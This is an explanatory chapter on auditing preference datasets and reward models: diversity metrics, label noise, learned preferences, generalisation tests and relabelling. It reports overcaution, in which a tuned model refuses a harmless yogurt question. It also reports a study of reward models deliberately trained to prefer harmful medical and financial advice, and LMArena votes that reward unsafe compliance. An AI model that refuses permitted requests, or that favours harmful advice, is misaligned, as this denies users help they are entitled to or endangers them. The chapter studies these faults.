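For responses, a developer wants to know how many really different answers a candidate set contains. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure that ecologists use for the number of species in a habitat. The user first chooses a similarity function, which gives every pair of responses a number, usually from 0 for wholly different to 1 for the same. With n responses, these numbers fill an n × n table. Dividing the table by n and computing its eigenvalues gives n numbers, λ₁ to λₙ, that add up to one. Each is the share of the table that one independent pattern of similarity accounts for. Then

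Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy. It is zero when a single eigenvalue equals 1 and largest when all of them are equal.

| Candidate set | Eigenvalues above zero | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Four identical responses | 1 | 1 |
| Three alike, one wholly different | 3/4, 1/4 | 1.75 |
| Two alike, and two others alike | 1/2, 1/2 | 2 |
| Four wholly different responses | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 |

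The score is an effective number of different responses. Two partly similar responses count as between one and two. For example, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 counts as 1.38.

The score depends heavily on the similarity function. Suppose four replies to a grieving user recommend a walk, a call to a friend, a counsellor and a diary. The score is 4 if replies count as similar when they give the same advice, but 1 if they count as similar when they are equally secular. The second score is the relevant one for a user who wanted a religious reply. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem when they checked for traditional and survival-oriented answers, because they named the values in advance.

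A developer should also compute the Vendi score separately for each prompt's set of candidate responses. If a dataset has 100 prompts on unrelated subjects, each with two identical responses, the 200 responses together have a Vendi score of 100. But each pair scores 1, and raters would have no basis for preferring either response.

Because the Vendi Score needs no reference dataset, it is easy to use but cannot distinguish useful variety from useless variety. A dataset with four distinct, equally common kinds of gibberish scores 4, the same as one with four such kinds of useful text. Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

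Many researchers measure diversity by the average distance between responses, but this average hardly changes once a dataset is fairly varied. When responses fall into equally common groups, identical within each group and completely different between groups, the average is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, while the Vendi score rises from 2 to 4 to 8.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such differences matter in practice. It compares 21 measures that use embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The paper divides diversity into *variety* (how many categories there are), *balance* (how evenly the items fill them) and *disparity* (how different the categories are). The researchers built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying one of these properties at a time in five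 steps, and scored how correctly each measure ranked the sets, with 1 for a perfect ranking.

A measure called Graph Entropy scored 0.88 on average, and the Vendi score 0.77. Average distance scored about half what it had on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. None of the measures responded to only one of the three components, so a rise in the Vendi score doesn't show whether a dataset has gained new kinds of answer or only a more even mixture of the old ones.

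Some results depended on the embedding model, and an embedding built to capture writing style could not rank the sets by topic. The test also used single sentences, which are much shorter than most chatbot answers. Because it checked only the order of the scores, it supports using them to compare two datasets but not to set a minimum score for a good dataset.

### Counting raters

For raters, the shortfall formula should use each group's share of the labels instead of its share of the people, because some raters contribute more labels than others. Suppose ten people make 1,000 comparisons each and another 90 make ten each. The dataset has 100 raters, but ten of them supplied 92% of the labels. If two labels have a similarity of 1 when they come from the same person and 0 otherwise, the Vendi formula gives an effective number of about 16 raters.

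The number of ratings per pair affects whether disagreement will be visible. If opinion on a pair is split 60–40, three raters will all agree 28% of the time, which makes many divided questions look settled. Ten raters will all agree less than 1% of the time.

Matching raters to the population by age, sex and country is only weak evidence that their values match too, since most of the variation in the five-country survey was within countries. Overall shares can also hide missing combinations of rater group and topic. For example, a dataset may have enough Indian raters and enough questions about family life, but no Indian rater who judged one of those questions.

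### Does more data help?

Counts describe a dataset but don't show what a reward model can learn from it. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) proposed testing this by training reward models on altered versions of the data. They varied each dataset's size, its share of wrong labels, and the contrast between the two responses in each pair. They used HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, an LMArena release and about 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They trained the reward models from four starting models with 350 million to seven billion parameters.

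More data improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, though larger models gained less. PKU-SafeRLHF had the largest average gain per doubling of the data, 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the model. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback gave the best results for chat at every size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety, and 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

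Shen and colleagues also measured how much of each dataset reward models needed to reach 95% of their final accuracy. The models needed 10–25% of HH-RLHF but at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF, which the researchers take as a sign that PKU-SafeRLHF is less repetitive. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because half of PKU-SafeRLHF's 30,000 pairs is about as many as a tenth of HH-RLHF. In support of their reading, the researchers note that accuracy levelled off sooner with the LMArena release, which is similar in size to PKU-SafeRLHF.

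Later work with far more data also found that the benefit depends on the test. *WorldPM* (2025) describes preference models of up to 72 billion parameters, trained on 15 million pairs from public forums. The models got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers as the data grew, but showed no such trend on tests of subjective preference. Those tests record the tastes of a limited number of people or of an AI model, so more pairs from other people probably wouldn't help much.

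*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each. A square-root-logarithmic curve, which rises more and more slowly, fitted the results well. One large reward model supplied every label, so the experiment can't measure the effect of adding raters.

### Do the labels survive errors?

Shen and colleagues measured robustness by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each reward model kept when 30% of the labels were wrong.

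| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMArena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

A short calculation explains why so many errors do so little damage. If a share f of the labels is flipped at random, then

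observed win rate = f + (1 − 2f) × true win rate

If each label is flipped with probability f = 0.3, a response that truly wins 90% of the time appears to win 66% of the time, and one that truly wins 60% appears to win 54%. The better response still wins more often for any f below one half, and accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. But the gap between the scores shrinks, from 2.2 to 0.66 in the first case. In the experiments, the models' predicted probabilities also moved towards 50%.

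The percentages in the table look better than they are because random guessing is right half the time. A reward model with 65% accuracy would keep 77% of that accuracy if it only guessed, so Llama 2 7B's result on HH-RLHF may mean that it lost nearly everything it had learned. Even keeping 95% of a 65% accuracy would mean losing about a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing.

Random errors are also the least harmful kind, because they don't favour any trait. Labels that consistently favour one trait have far more influence, as the formatting experiments showed with about a hundred pairs that favoured lists. A dataset can therefore do well in the flipping test and still give a model a bad habit.

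A developer can look for wrong labels in a dataset by scoring its pairs with an independent reward model. When Djuhera and colleagues did this, the rejected response scored higher in 20–30% of the pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Those pairs are worth reading, but they aren't necessarily mislabelled. Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates of 73–76% among the people who judged two early datasets, so human disagreement alone could explain a mismatch on about a quarter of the labels.

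### How different are the two responses?

Shen and colleagues also measured the contrast between the two responses in each pair by computing the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. HH-RLHF had many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback, probably because HH-RLHF's responses all came from one family of models. They then trained models on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and compared the results with those from a random sample of the same size. The high-contrast pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

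That result gives developers little reason to discard pairs whose two answers are similar. Embeddings mostly capture subject and style, so a measure built on them can miss whether an answer is correct. For example, an answer that recommends 5 mg of a medicine and one that recommends 50 mg may have almost identical embeddings, but a medical assistant has to learn to tell them apart.

### Finding preferences that nobody listed

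Similarity scores show how far apart two responses are but not how they differ. Movva and colleagues developed What's In My Human Feedback, a method for producing a written list of the differences without anyone having to guess them first. In the earlier example of a user panicking over a presentation, response A is brisk and response B is warm.

The first step is to embed both responses, which turns each into a list of 1,536 numbers, and subtract one list from the other. This cancels out much of what the responses share, such as being about presentations.

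The next step trains a *sparse autoencoder* on these differences. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few recurring patterns:

e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Here e(A) and e(B) are the embeddings, and the 32 patterns d, called features, are the same for the whole dataset. Each number z measures how strongly one feature appears in a given pair, and on average only about four of them aren't zero. The sign of z shows which response has more of the feature. If one feature corresponds to acknowledging the user's feelings, its z would be negative for this pair, because B does this more than A.

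For each feature, a language model then reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if those judgements correlate with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features pass this test in a typical dataset.

Only the final step uses the labels. For each feature, the researchers fit

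P(A wins) = σ( a + b × z + c × (length of A − length of B) )

The coefficient b measures how strongly the feature predicts the raters' choice between responses of similar length. The researchers convert it into a change in win rate.

The features are the dataset's measurable preferences, and those with a clear effect on the win rate are its expressed preferences. Since the first three steps need no labels, a developer can run them before paying any raters. PRISM and Community Alignment both told their raters to start conversations about values, but their measurable preferences differed. PRISM's responses differed from one another mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. Community Alignment's differences would have been more useful to a developer who wanted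 to learn about values.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tülu 3 mixture. They judged the features by AUC, the chance of ranking a randomly picked win above a randomly picked loss. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model, so they captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

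The datasets behind this average differ widely. On LMArena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the list of features covers nearly everything the reward model learned. On HH-RLHF, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the list is missing most of what predicts those raters' choices.

Raters' own explanations offer another check. Some Community Alignment raters wrote down why they preferred a response. Of 5,000 such explanations, 60% matched at least one feature active in the pair of responses being compared, versus 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

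*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) looks for the preferences in a dataset by having a language model propose written principles, then testing whether a model that follows them can reproduce the original labels. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, 28 of its top 50 principles predicted the labels, compared with 43 of 50 features from their own method. It also missed LMArena voters' dislike of refusals. But its principles are broader and easier to turn into instructions, and each method found preferences that the other did not.

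### Datasets that contradict each other

Formatted answers and direct, relevant ones tended to be preferred across the datasets. Most other preferences appeared in only one or a few datasets, and some reversed from one dataset to another.

| Trait | Raised the win rate | Lowered the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes and an informal tone | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
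| Refusing a harmful request | HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF | LMArena |

The datasets conflict most seriously over refusals. A refusal lowered the win rate by 31 points in LMArena, whereas complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues also used the method to identify the pairs behind each effect, and then relabelled the worst of the LMArena votes.

The difference between Reddit and HH-RLHF partly reflects their settings. The Reddit data compare people's comments, ranked by upvotes on a public forum where readers may have come for jokes, while HH-RLHF's paid raters were judging an assistant. If a developer mixes the two datasets, opposite preferences can cancel out, as they do between raters. A reward model might still learn both preferences if the prompts make the setting clear. Otherwise, it will learn a compromise that suits neither group.

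In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that the sustainability advice was usually irrelevant to the request. One user who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was told to rent something or visit a thrift shop, and a beginner who wanted to build a website got advice about renewable energy. The instruction to represent diverse values had evidently led the model to bring up values when the request didn't call for them. Hostility to environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation for the lower win rate, because about 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

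The size of the penalty for mentioning the environment also varied with the raters' politics, so irrelevance doesn't fully explain it. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions the environment, even when the user asked about it.

### Which preferences vary most between people

Community Alignment records which rater made each choice, so the researchers could also estimate how much each preference differs from person to person. Raters differed by far the most on whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. The average coefficient was −0.37, meaning that most people preferred lists, but the standard deviation between raters was 0.42. An estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. This preference varied with age, education and gender.

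The next most divisive traits, with standard deviations of about 0.22, included sustainability, practical suggestions rather than ethical critiques, and cultural or spiritual reflections. Opinions of spiritual reflections varied strongly with politics, and preferences for traditional, cautious choices varied by country. Raters differed least over whether an answer mentioned food or the outdoors.

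A developer could use such a list to decide where one setting will work for everybody and where users need a choice. Letting people choose between lists and paragraphs carries little risk, but adapting to their politics carries more, and these measurements can't determine whether a model should do it.

### What the features leave out

The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. They also removed non-English prompts. The method therefore does not show whether raters noticed wrong answers, or reveal preferences that exist only in Hindi or Portuguese conversations.

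It also leaves the prompt out of the embeddings. A trait that wins on half of the prompts and loses on the other half will have a measured effect close to zero, even if raters feel strongly about it each time. On HH-RLHF, including interactions between prompt and response improved embedding-based predictions from 0.647 to 0.674, so some of the dataset's preferences probably depend on the request. The method can also miss rare traits, since 32 features can't include everything that appears in a fraction of a percent of the pairs.

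The win rates are correlations. Markdown formatting was associated with a 19-point higher win rate in LMArena, with length held equal, but counterfactual pairs are needed to show whether the formatting itself caused the difference. The correlation still matters because a reward model may learn to favour a trait whether or not it caused the raters' choices.

### An order of checks for an unknown dataset

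The first four checks below don't use the labels. They come first because relabelling can't repair a gap in the prompts or responses.

1. Write down the intended users, languages and tasks, with rough shares. Without them, none of the later figures can show a gap.
2. Count the prompts, duplicates, raters, labels per rater and ratings per pair.
3. Sort the prompts by topic and language, calculate the shortfalls and read about 20 prompts in each important category.
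4. List the traits that matter to the intended users, and check how often the responses to one prompt differ in them.
5. Regress the labels on those traits and on any that an automatic method finds. Read the pairs behind the largest effects, especially on refusals.
6. Have experts or a program check a sample of chosen responses for correctness.
7. Build pairs that differ only in a suspicious trait, to find out whether the trait itself is being rewarded.
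8. Train small reward models on a quarter, half and all of the data, and test them on fresh comparisons from the intended users. If the last half adds nothing, spend the remaining budget on the largest shortfall.

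## Testing whether the model adapts to new contexts

Fresh comparisons from the intended users are the best test of a preference dataset, but a developer may not have any yet. Existing data can stand in for them. The developer removes every pair from one user group, language, task or response-writing model, trains a reward model on the rest, and calculates

gap = accuracy on new pairs from the groups used in training − accuracy on pairs from the group left out

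If the reward model picks the preferred response in 75% of new pairs from English speakers and 60% of pairs from Hindi speakers, who were not represented in the training data, the gap is 15 percentage points.

Some of that gap may be unrelated to adaptation, because the responses in the Hindi speakers' pairs may be closer in quality or the labels noisier. To check, the developer can train a second reward model on the same number of pairs, including some from other Hindi speakers, and test both models on the same Hindi pairs. If the second model reaches only 62%, leaving the group out lowered accuracy by just two points.

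### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers usually shuffle all their preference pairs and set aside a random tenth for testing. The same people, response-writing models and labelling instructions then appear in both parts, so anything the reward model has learned about them also helps it on the test. According to *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), an ordinary test set measures whether a reward model has learned the preferences in its source, while a test set from another source measures whether what it learned is still useful. The study trains on one source at a time and tests on all the others, using no examples from the target source, even to adjust settings.

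Averaging also hides failures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that high accuracy on held-out pairs can coexist with systematic failure on some prompts or for a minority of raters. Suppose 5% of the test pairs come from Hindi speakers. A reward model that guesses at random on those pairs and is correct on 75% of the others still scores 73.75% overall.

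### RMGAP: four styles, each right once

Most tests of reward models assume that one response to a prompt is best for everybody. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a test in which the best response depends on who is asking and why. The test has 1,097 sets of four responses, covering chat, creative writing, reasoning (maths and code), and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

For each set, a program chose four style profiles. Each profile specified how formal, concise, technical, objective and tightly structured a response should be, each on a scale of five levels. Any two profiles in a set had to differ by a total of at least eight levels across the five scales, out of a possible 20. A language model, usually the same one for the whole set, then wrote a response to fit each profile.

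After the responses were written, a model read all four together and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation that only that response would suit, without naming the style. In a set about armed robbery, for example, someone drafting legal documents needs the terse, formal definition, and someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers needs the long, chatty explanation. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, making 12 prompts per set.

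A reward model with fixed preferences would rank the four responses in the same order every time. It would get exactly half of the pairs right and pick the right response exactly a quarter of the time, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy above these levels means that the reward model's scores depend on the request.

| Model | Right on pairs | Picked the right one of four |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, asked to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% |
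| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 8B | 69.97% | 49.16% |
| Skywork V2, from Llama 3.1 8B | 67.99% | 46.62% |
| First Skywork model, from Llama 3.1 8B | 64.66% | 42.06% |
| Tülu 3 reward model, 8B | 62.68% | 39.26% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO, 8B, used as a reward model | 55.38% | 31.07% |
| Guessing, or one fixed taste | 50% | 25% |

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, counting a language model more than once if they prompted it in different ways. Qwen3 235B, a general language model, picked the right response most often, at 49.27%. But it ranked the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a request only 16% of the time. The much smaller Skywork model did so 58% of the time and was almost as accurate, so it would probably be the better choice for training.

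Picking the best of four responses less than half the time is consistent with being right on 70% of pairs. A reward model that is right on 70% of pairs should pick the best of four about 47% of the time if its errors follow a bell curve. A few models scored below 25%, mainly because Zhou and Li had them rate each response with a whole number from 1 to 10 and counted ties as failures.

Zhou and Li don't report how often people pick the intended response, so it is unclear what a good score would be. Language models wrote all the text and did most of the checking, and people inspected a random fifth of the sets. Because the prompts describe the user's needs, RMGAP tests whether a reward model can use information about the user. This is easier than predicting that a grieving user who hasn't mentioned religion would welcome a religious reply. The test is only in English.

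### What two Skywork models show about data

Comparing the two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B gives a rough idea of how much the training data matter. For the first model, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024, *Skywork-Reward*) assembled about 82,000 preference pairs. Almost three-quarters were synthetic conversations written by Llama models and labelled by another reward model. Half of those conversations were about maths, and 1.3% were creative writing.

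*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the data for the second, which consist of 26 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. People checked a small share of them under a strict protocol. Language models labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked ones as examples, and reward models helped decide which of the remaining pairs to keep or relabel.

The second model was trained on over 300 times as many pairs as the first, and its accuracy on RMGAP's pairs was 3.3 points higher. Its average across seven standard benchmarks was 85.8, compared with 69.1 for a revised version of the first model, a gain of 16.7 points. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but the new data seem to have improved the model's judgement of general quality much more than its ability to adapt to the request.

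Starting from Qwen instead of Llama, with the same V2 data, added another two points on RMGAP. The Qwen version scores lower on the standard benchmarks, averaging 79.3, so a developer who chose by that average would have picked the Llama version, which adapts less well.

These comparisons can't show that more diverse data caused the 3.3-point gain, because the two datasets also differ in size, sources, topics and labelling, and the training settings changed too. The mix of topics doesn't explain the pattern well. The first model learned largely from maths, yet it did slightly worse on RMGAP's reasoning sets than on its writing sets. The new data raised the writing score by only 2.2 points, compared with 4.2 for chat and 5.1 for the safety questions. A clean test would train the same starting model with the same settings on datasets that differ only in their range of styles.

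### What reward models memorise

A reward model may fail in a new context because it has learned facts about its dataset instead of facts about preferences. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such lessons in PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. They made 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, dividing the data by person so that no rater's pairs appeared in both training and testing. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They trained a small reward model on every subset and calculated

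memorisation of a pair = average probability of its label when the pair was in training − average probability when it was left out

If the reward models gave a label an average probability of 90% when trained on the pair and 40% when not, the memorisation score is the difference, 0.5. A score near zero can mean that the models were right in both cases or wrong in both, so the researchers also examined the two averages separately. To make memorisation easier to see, they trained the models for three passes over the data, although accuracy on new pairs was best after one.

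The pairs that the reward models memorised most tended to be those where the rater strongly preferred one response. Stronger preferences went with better predictions on pairs seen in training but made little difference on unseen ones. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, because a good reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the exceptions. The training method partly explains the result in PRISM, where the loss took the strength of each preference into account. The same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss didn't include preference strength, but the researchers had to estimate that strength from other people's choices.

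In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which of the 21 models had written each response. The reward models' input didn't include this information, but they evidently detected it from the text. When the rejected response came from a generally popular model, the reward models performed moderately worse on pairs they had been trained on and much worse on new pairs.

In Community Alignment, predictions for unseen raters were much worse when those raters had at most a secondary education. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Their English and choice of topics were similar to other raters', so Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the reward models had learned an artefact of the recruitment. But education and recruitment wave almost coincide, and the data can't rule out that these raters had different preferences.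 In either case, splitting the data randomly by pair would have made the problem harder to see.

A cue such as which model wrote a response is a shortcut feature, and it predicts preferences only where the same models are compared. If one model wins 70% of its comparisons, a reward model that recognises its phrasing can be right on 70% of those pairs without using the question. During RLHF, however, every response comes from the model being trained, so the cue doesn't help distinguish good responses from bad ones. RMGAP also removes the cue, because one model normally wrote all four responses in a set.

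Length and compliance caused a similar problem. The reward models predicted unseen pairs well when the longer or more compliant response won, but had to memorise many of the pairs in which a short answer or a refusal won. The most heavily memorised pairs in PRISM included some in which the winning response was a single word. Such reward models would probably do badly on tasks where users want a plain yes or no.

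These are correlations from reward models with one billion parameters, and each pair was left out only five times, so the estimates are noisy. A smaller run with three billion parameters gave similar results. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend that test sets leave out whole groups of users or whole models that write the responses.

### Other languages and cultures

The usual multilingual test, M-RewardBench, consists of English prompts and responses that professionals translated into 22 other languages, with the original preference labels kept. It therefore tests whether a reward model can recognise the better response in Hindi, for example, but not whether Hindi speakers would have chosen the same response.

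By that measure, *mR3* (2025) reported that reward models still did worse in languages other than English. Newer ones are better. *CroCo* (2026) found that the Qwen version of Skywork V2 beat the models originally tested on the benchmark.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) used the same translated material and reports that model evaluators give higher scores to responses in languages with less training text. This bias also doesn't show up in accuracy on pairs, which stays the same if both responses in a pair gain two points. It is harmless in RLHF as long as all the responses to a prompt are in one language. It matters if a developer keeps only responses above a fixed score, because weaker answers in the favoured languages would pass.

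For languages with hardly any preference data, a reward model can use examples from related languages. *Relic* (2025) adds examples from languages such as Hindi and Bengali to the reward model's input when the model judges text in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri or Odia. Its preference pairs are again translations of English datasets, so this approach helps the model understand the language more than it helps it learn local preferences.

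Other researchers test cultural judgement directly. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduced a benchmark for ten cultures that covers everyday knowledge, values, safety and language use. *CRISP* (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on judgements about proper conduct in particular cultural situations. When used to pick the best of several responses, both beat much larger general reward models on two benchmarks, one from outside the project. Relevant data evidently made up for the difference in size, but this is weaker evidence that a reward model can adapt to a culture absent from its data.

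In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) conclude, more pessimistically, that models tuned to one set of preferences can't recognise a different set, and are therefore unfit to judge on behalf of people who hold it. They compared the average activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text) for chosen and rejected responses. On standard datasets such as UltraFeedback, these averages differed even before any tuning, and tuning increased the distance between them by up to 40%. On PRISM, they also differed clearly in the untuned models, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the tuned ones.

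The evidence doesn't establish this, because the distance between two averages is a poor measure of what a model can distinguish. On the standard datasets, the distance grew with tuning, but a simple classifier using the activations was about as accurate after tuning as before. Much of the information may likewise remain when the distance shrinks on PRISM. Oh and colleagues' general reward model still predicted 58.6% of choices in seven PRISM countries, which is poor but better than guessing.

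A model's stated verdicts can also be less accurate than a classifier's predictions from the model's activations. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked five models to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, the models were right 47–51% of the time, while the classifiers reached 57–62%. The direct test of the claim would compare how well tuned and untuned models predict the choices of particular PRISM groups, using the same kind of classifier for both.

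The same classifiers were 65–69% accurate on a multilingual preference dataset in seven languages, including Chinese, Russian and Japanese. In African languages, accuracy was usually above 70%, but it was only 58–60% for Amharic. The African-language test used sentiment labels, however, so it shows that the models can distinguish positive text from negative, which is easier than predicting preferences.

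### When a narrow lesson spreads too far

A reward model can also apply a learned preference in contexts where it doesn't belong. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained the two Skywork V2 models on 1,000 pairs of advice, either all medical or all financial, with the harmful response always marked as chosen. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure. The chosen response says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, and the rejected one says a doctor must see the child that day.

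They then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs from eight fields of advice. A different language model had written these pairs, so recognising the writer's style would not help. For comparison, they trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was chosen. The table shows how often the Llama version scored the harmful response higher.

| Test pairs | Before | After politeness pairs | After harmful medical pairs | After harmful financial pairs |
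|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Financial advice | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Relationship advice | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| All eight fields | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |

The reward model initially scored sound advice an average of 37 points above harmful advice. After ten of the 63 training updates, the gap had shrunk to between 8 and 9 points, though sound advice still scored higher over 90% of the time. Further training on harmful pairs reversed the order, leaving harmful advice about 3 points ahead. Training on politeness also cut the gap to 3 points, but sound advice still scored higher. Narrow training therefore weakened the reward model's existing distinctions even when the labels were harmless, and a small further change could then reverse them.

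The damage barely showed on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. The Llama version's score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after the financial pairs and to 78.5 after the medical ones, both still above the untouched Qwen version's 77.9.

The experiment is an extreme case, because the harmful pairs were the only data in the final round of training and all reinforced the same preference. A thousand such pairs scattered among 26 million might have much less effect. The reward models also usually still favoured the sound answer to open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, and their accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions fell by 7 to 11 points without reversing. They may have learned something closer to a preference for reassuring bad advice than a general preference for harm.

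A model may also apply ordinary preferences too broadly, such as the Community Alignment raters' dislike of irrelevant sustainability advice. Developers should therefore test the model in similar contexts where a preference should no longer apply, as well as in new ones where it should.

### From the reward model to the tuned model

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows how a faulty reward model can produce a faulty tuned model. Models tuned on HH-RLHF with a high weight on harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training scored such refusals highly, but a second reward model that wasn't used in training penalised them. The problem didn't arise on another dataset, BeaverTails, whose prompts really are harmful, so a test on harmful prompts alone would have missed it.

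Scoring responses with an independent reward model is a quick way to find such faults, but two reward models trained on similar data may share them. It is safer to have people from the new context compare the tuned model's responses with alternatives, and to score the same pairs with the reward model used in training. If the scores don't match people's preferences, the reward model has failed to adapt. If they match but the tuned model still writes the response people like less, the fault is in the later training. Perhaps that training included no prompts of this kind, or the model wrote the better response too rarely to be rewarded for it.

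A reward model's test score predicts the tuned model's quality better for some uses than for others. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores strongly predict results when a reward model only picks the best of several finished responses. For RLHF, results also depended on whether the reward model and the model being trained came from the same family. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) starts from evidence that more accurate reward models don't always produce better language models.

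A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher, while training also depends on the size of the gap. Suppose that a user wants a paragraph, and that before training the model writes a paragraph half the time and a list the other half. If the reward model scores the paragraph 0.02 points higher, the optimal RLHF policy at β = 0.1 writes paragraphs 55% of the time. With a gap of 0.5 points, it writes them 99% of the time. Both reward models rank this pair correctly, but only the second trains the model to write paragraphs reliably.

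Neither Zhou and Li nor Puri and Prakash trained a language model with the reward models they tested, so the consequences for users are still a prediction. Puri and Prakash did use DPO to train the underlying language models directly on the harmful pairs. The Llama model then gave the harmful response a higher probability per token in 67–71% of test pairs, up from 25%. Yet a judge model found no misaligned answers among the DPO-trained models' 800 answers to open-ended questions. So training can greatly change how a model ranks two prepared responses before it changes what the model writes.

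Developers can also measure the gap in the tuned model itself. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, define it as

gap = share of answers at least as good as a reference answer on familiar test sets − the same share on unfamiliar ones

One study trained the old LLaMA 7B with several methods on the same mixture of general and safety data. DPO and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, best preserved the model's factual accuracy on unfamiliar instructions. PPO and DPO did best on safety. With ORPO, which trains without a reference model, safety dropped sharply on unfamiliar prompts.

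The size of these gaps is less reliable than the ranking of the methods, because the reference answers differed between test sets. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the reference answers for the unfamiliar safety prompts, which people then corrected, and it was also the judge. If the judge was biased towards its own style, every method would seem to adapt worse than it actually did.

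## Repairing a skewed dataset

How to repair a dataset depends on what is wrong with it. Swapping the label on a pair changes which response counts as better, but not the responses themselves. If every reply to a grieving user is secular, relabelling can only change which secular reply is preferred. It also cannot supply the judgements of Hindi speakers who were never asked.

| Fault | Repair | What the repair can't supply |
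|---|---|---|
| Raters chose responses that break the developer's own rules | Relabel those pairs | Better responses |
| A surface trait predicts the label | Add pairs in which the trait doesn't win | Evidence of when people want the trait |
| Misleading pairs have too much influence | Remove them or reduce their weight | Anything new |
| One dataset is weak where another is strong | Mix the datasets | Whatever both of them lack |
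| Prompts, responses or raters are missing | Collect them | – |

### Swapping the labels on unsafe votes

The LMArena votes against refusals are a fault of the first kind. Movva and colleagues measured how strongly each pair set a refusal against an unsafe answer, and swapped the labels on the most extreme pairs. They trained a small reward model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, on the original votes and on relabelled versions, then tested it on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. With the original votes, its safety accuracy was 8.9%, so it had learned something close to the reverse of the rule. Swapping 1,000 labels raised safety accuracy to 46.2%, still less than half, while scores for other skills, such as maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

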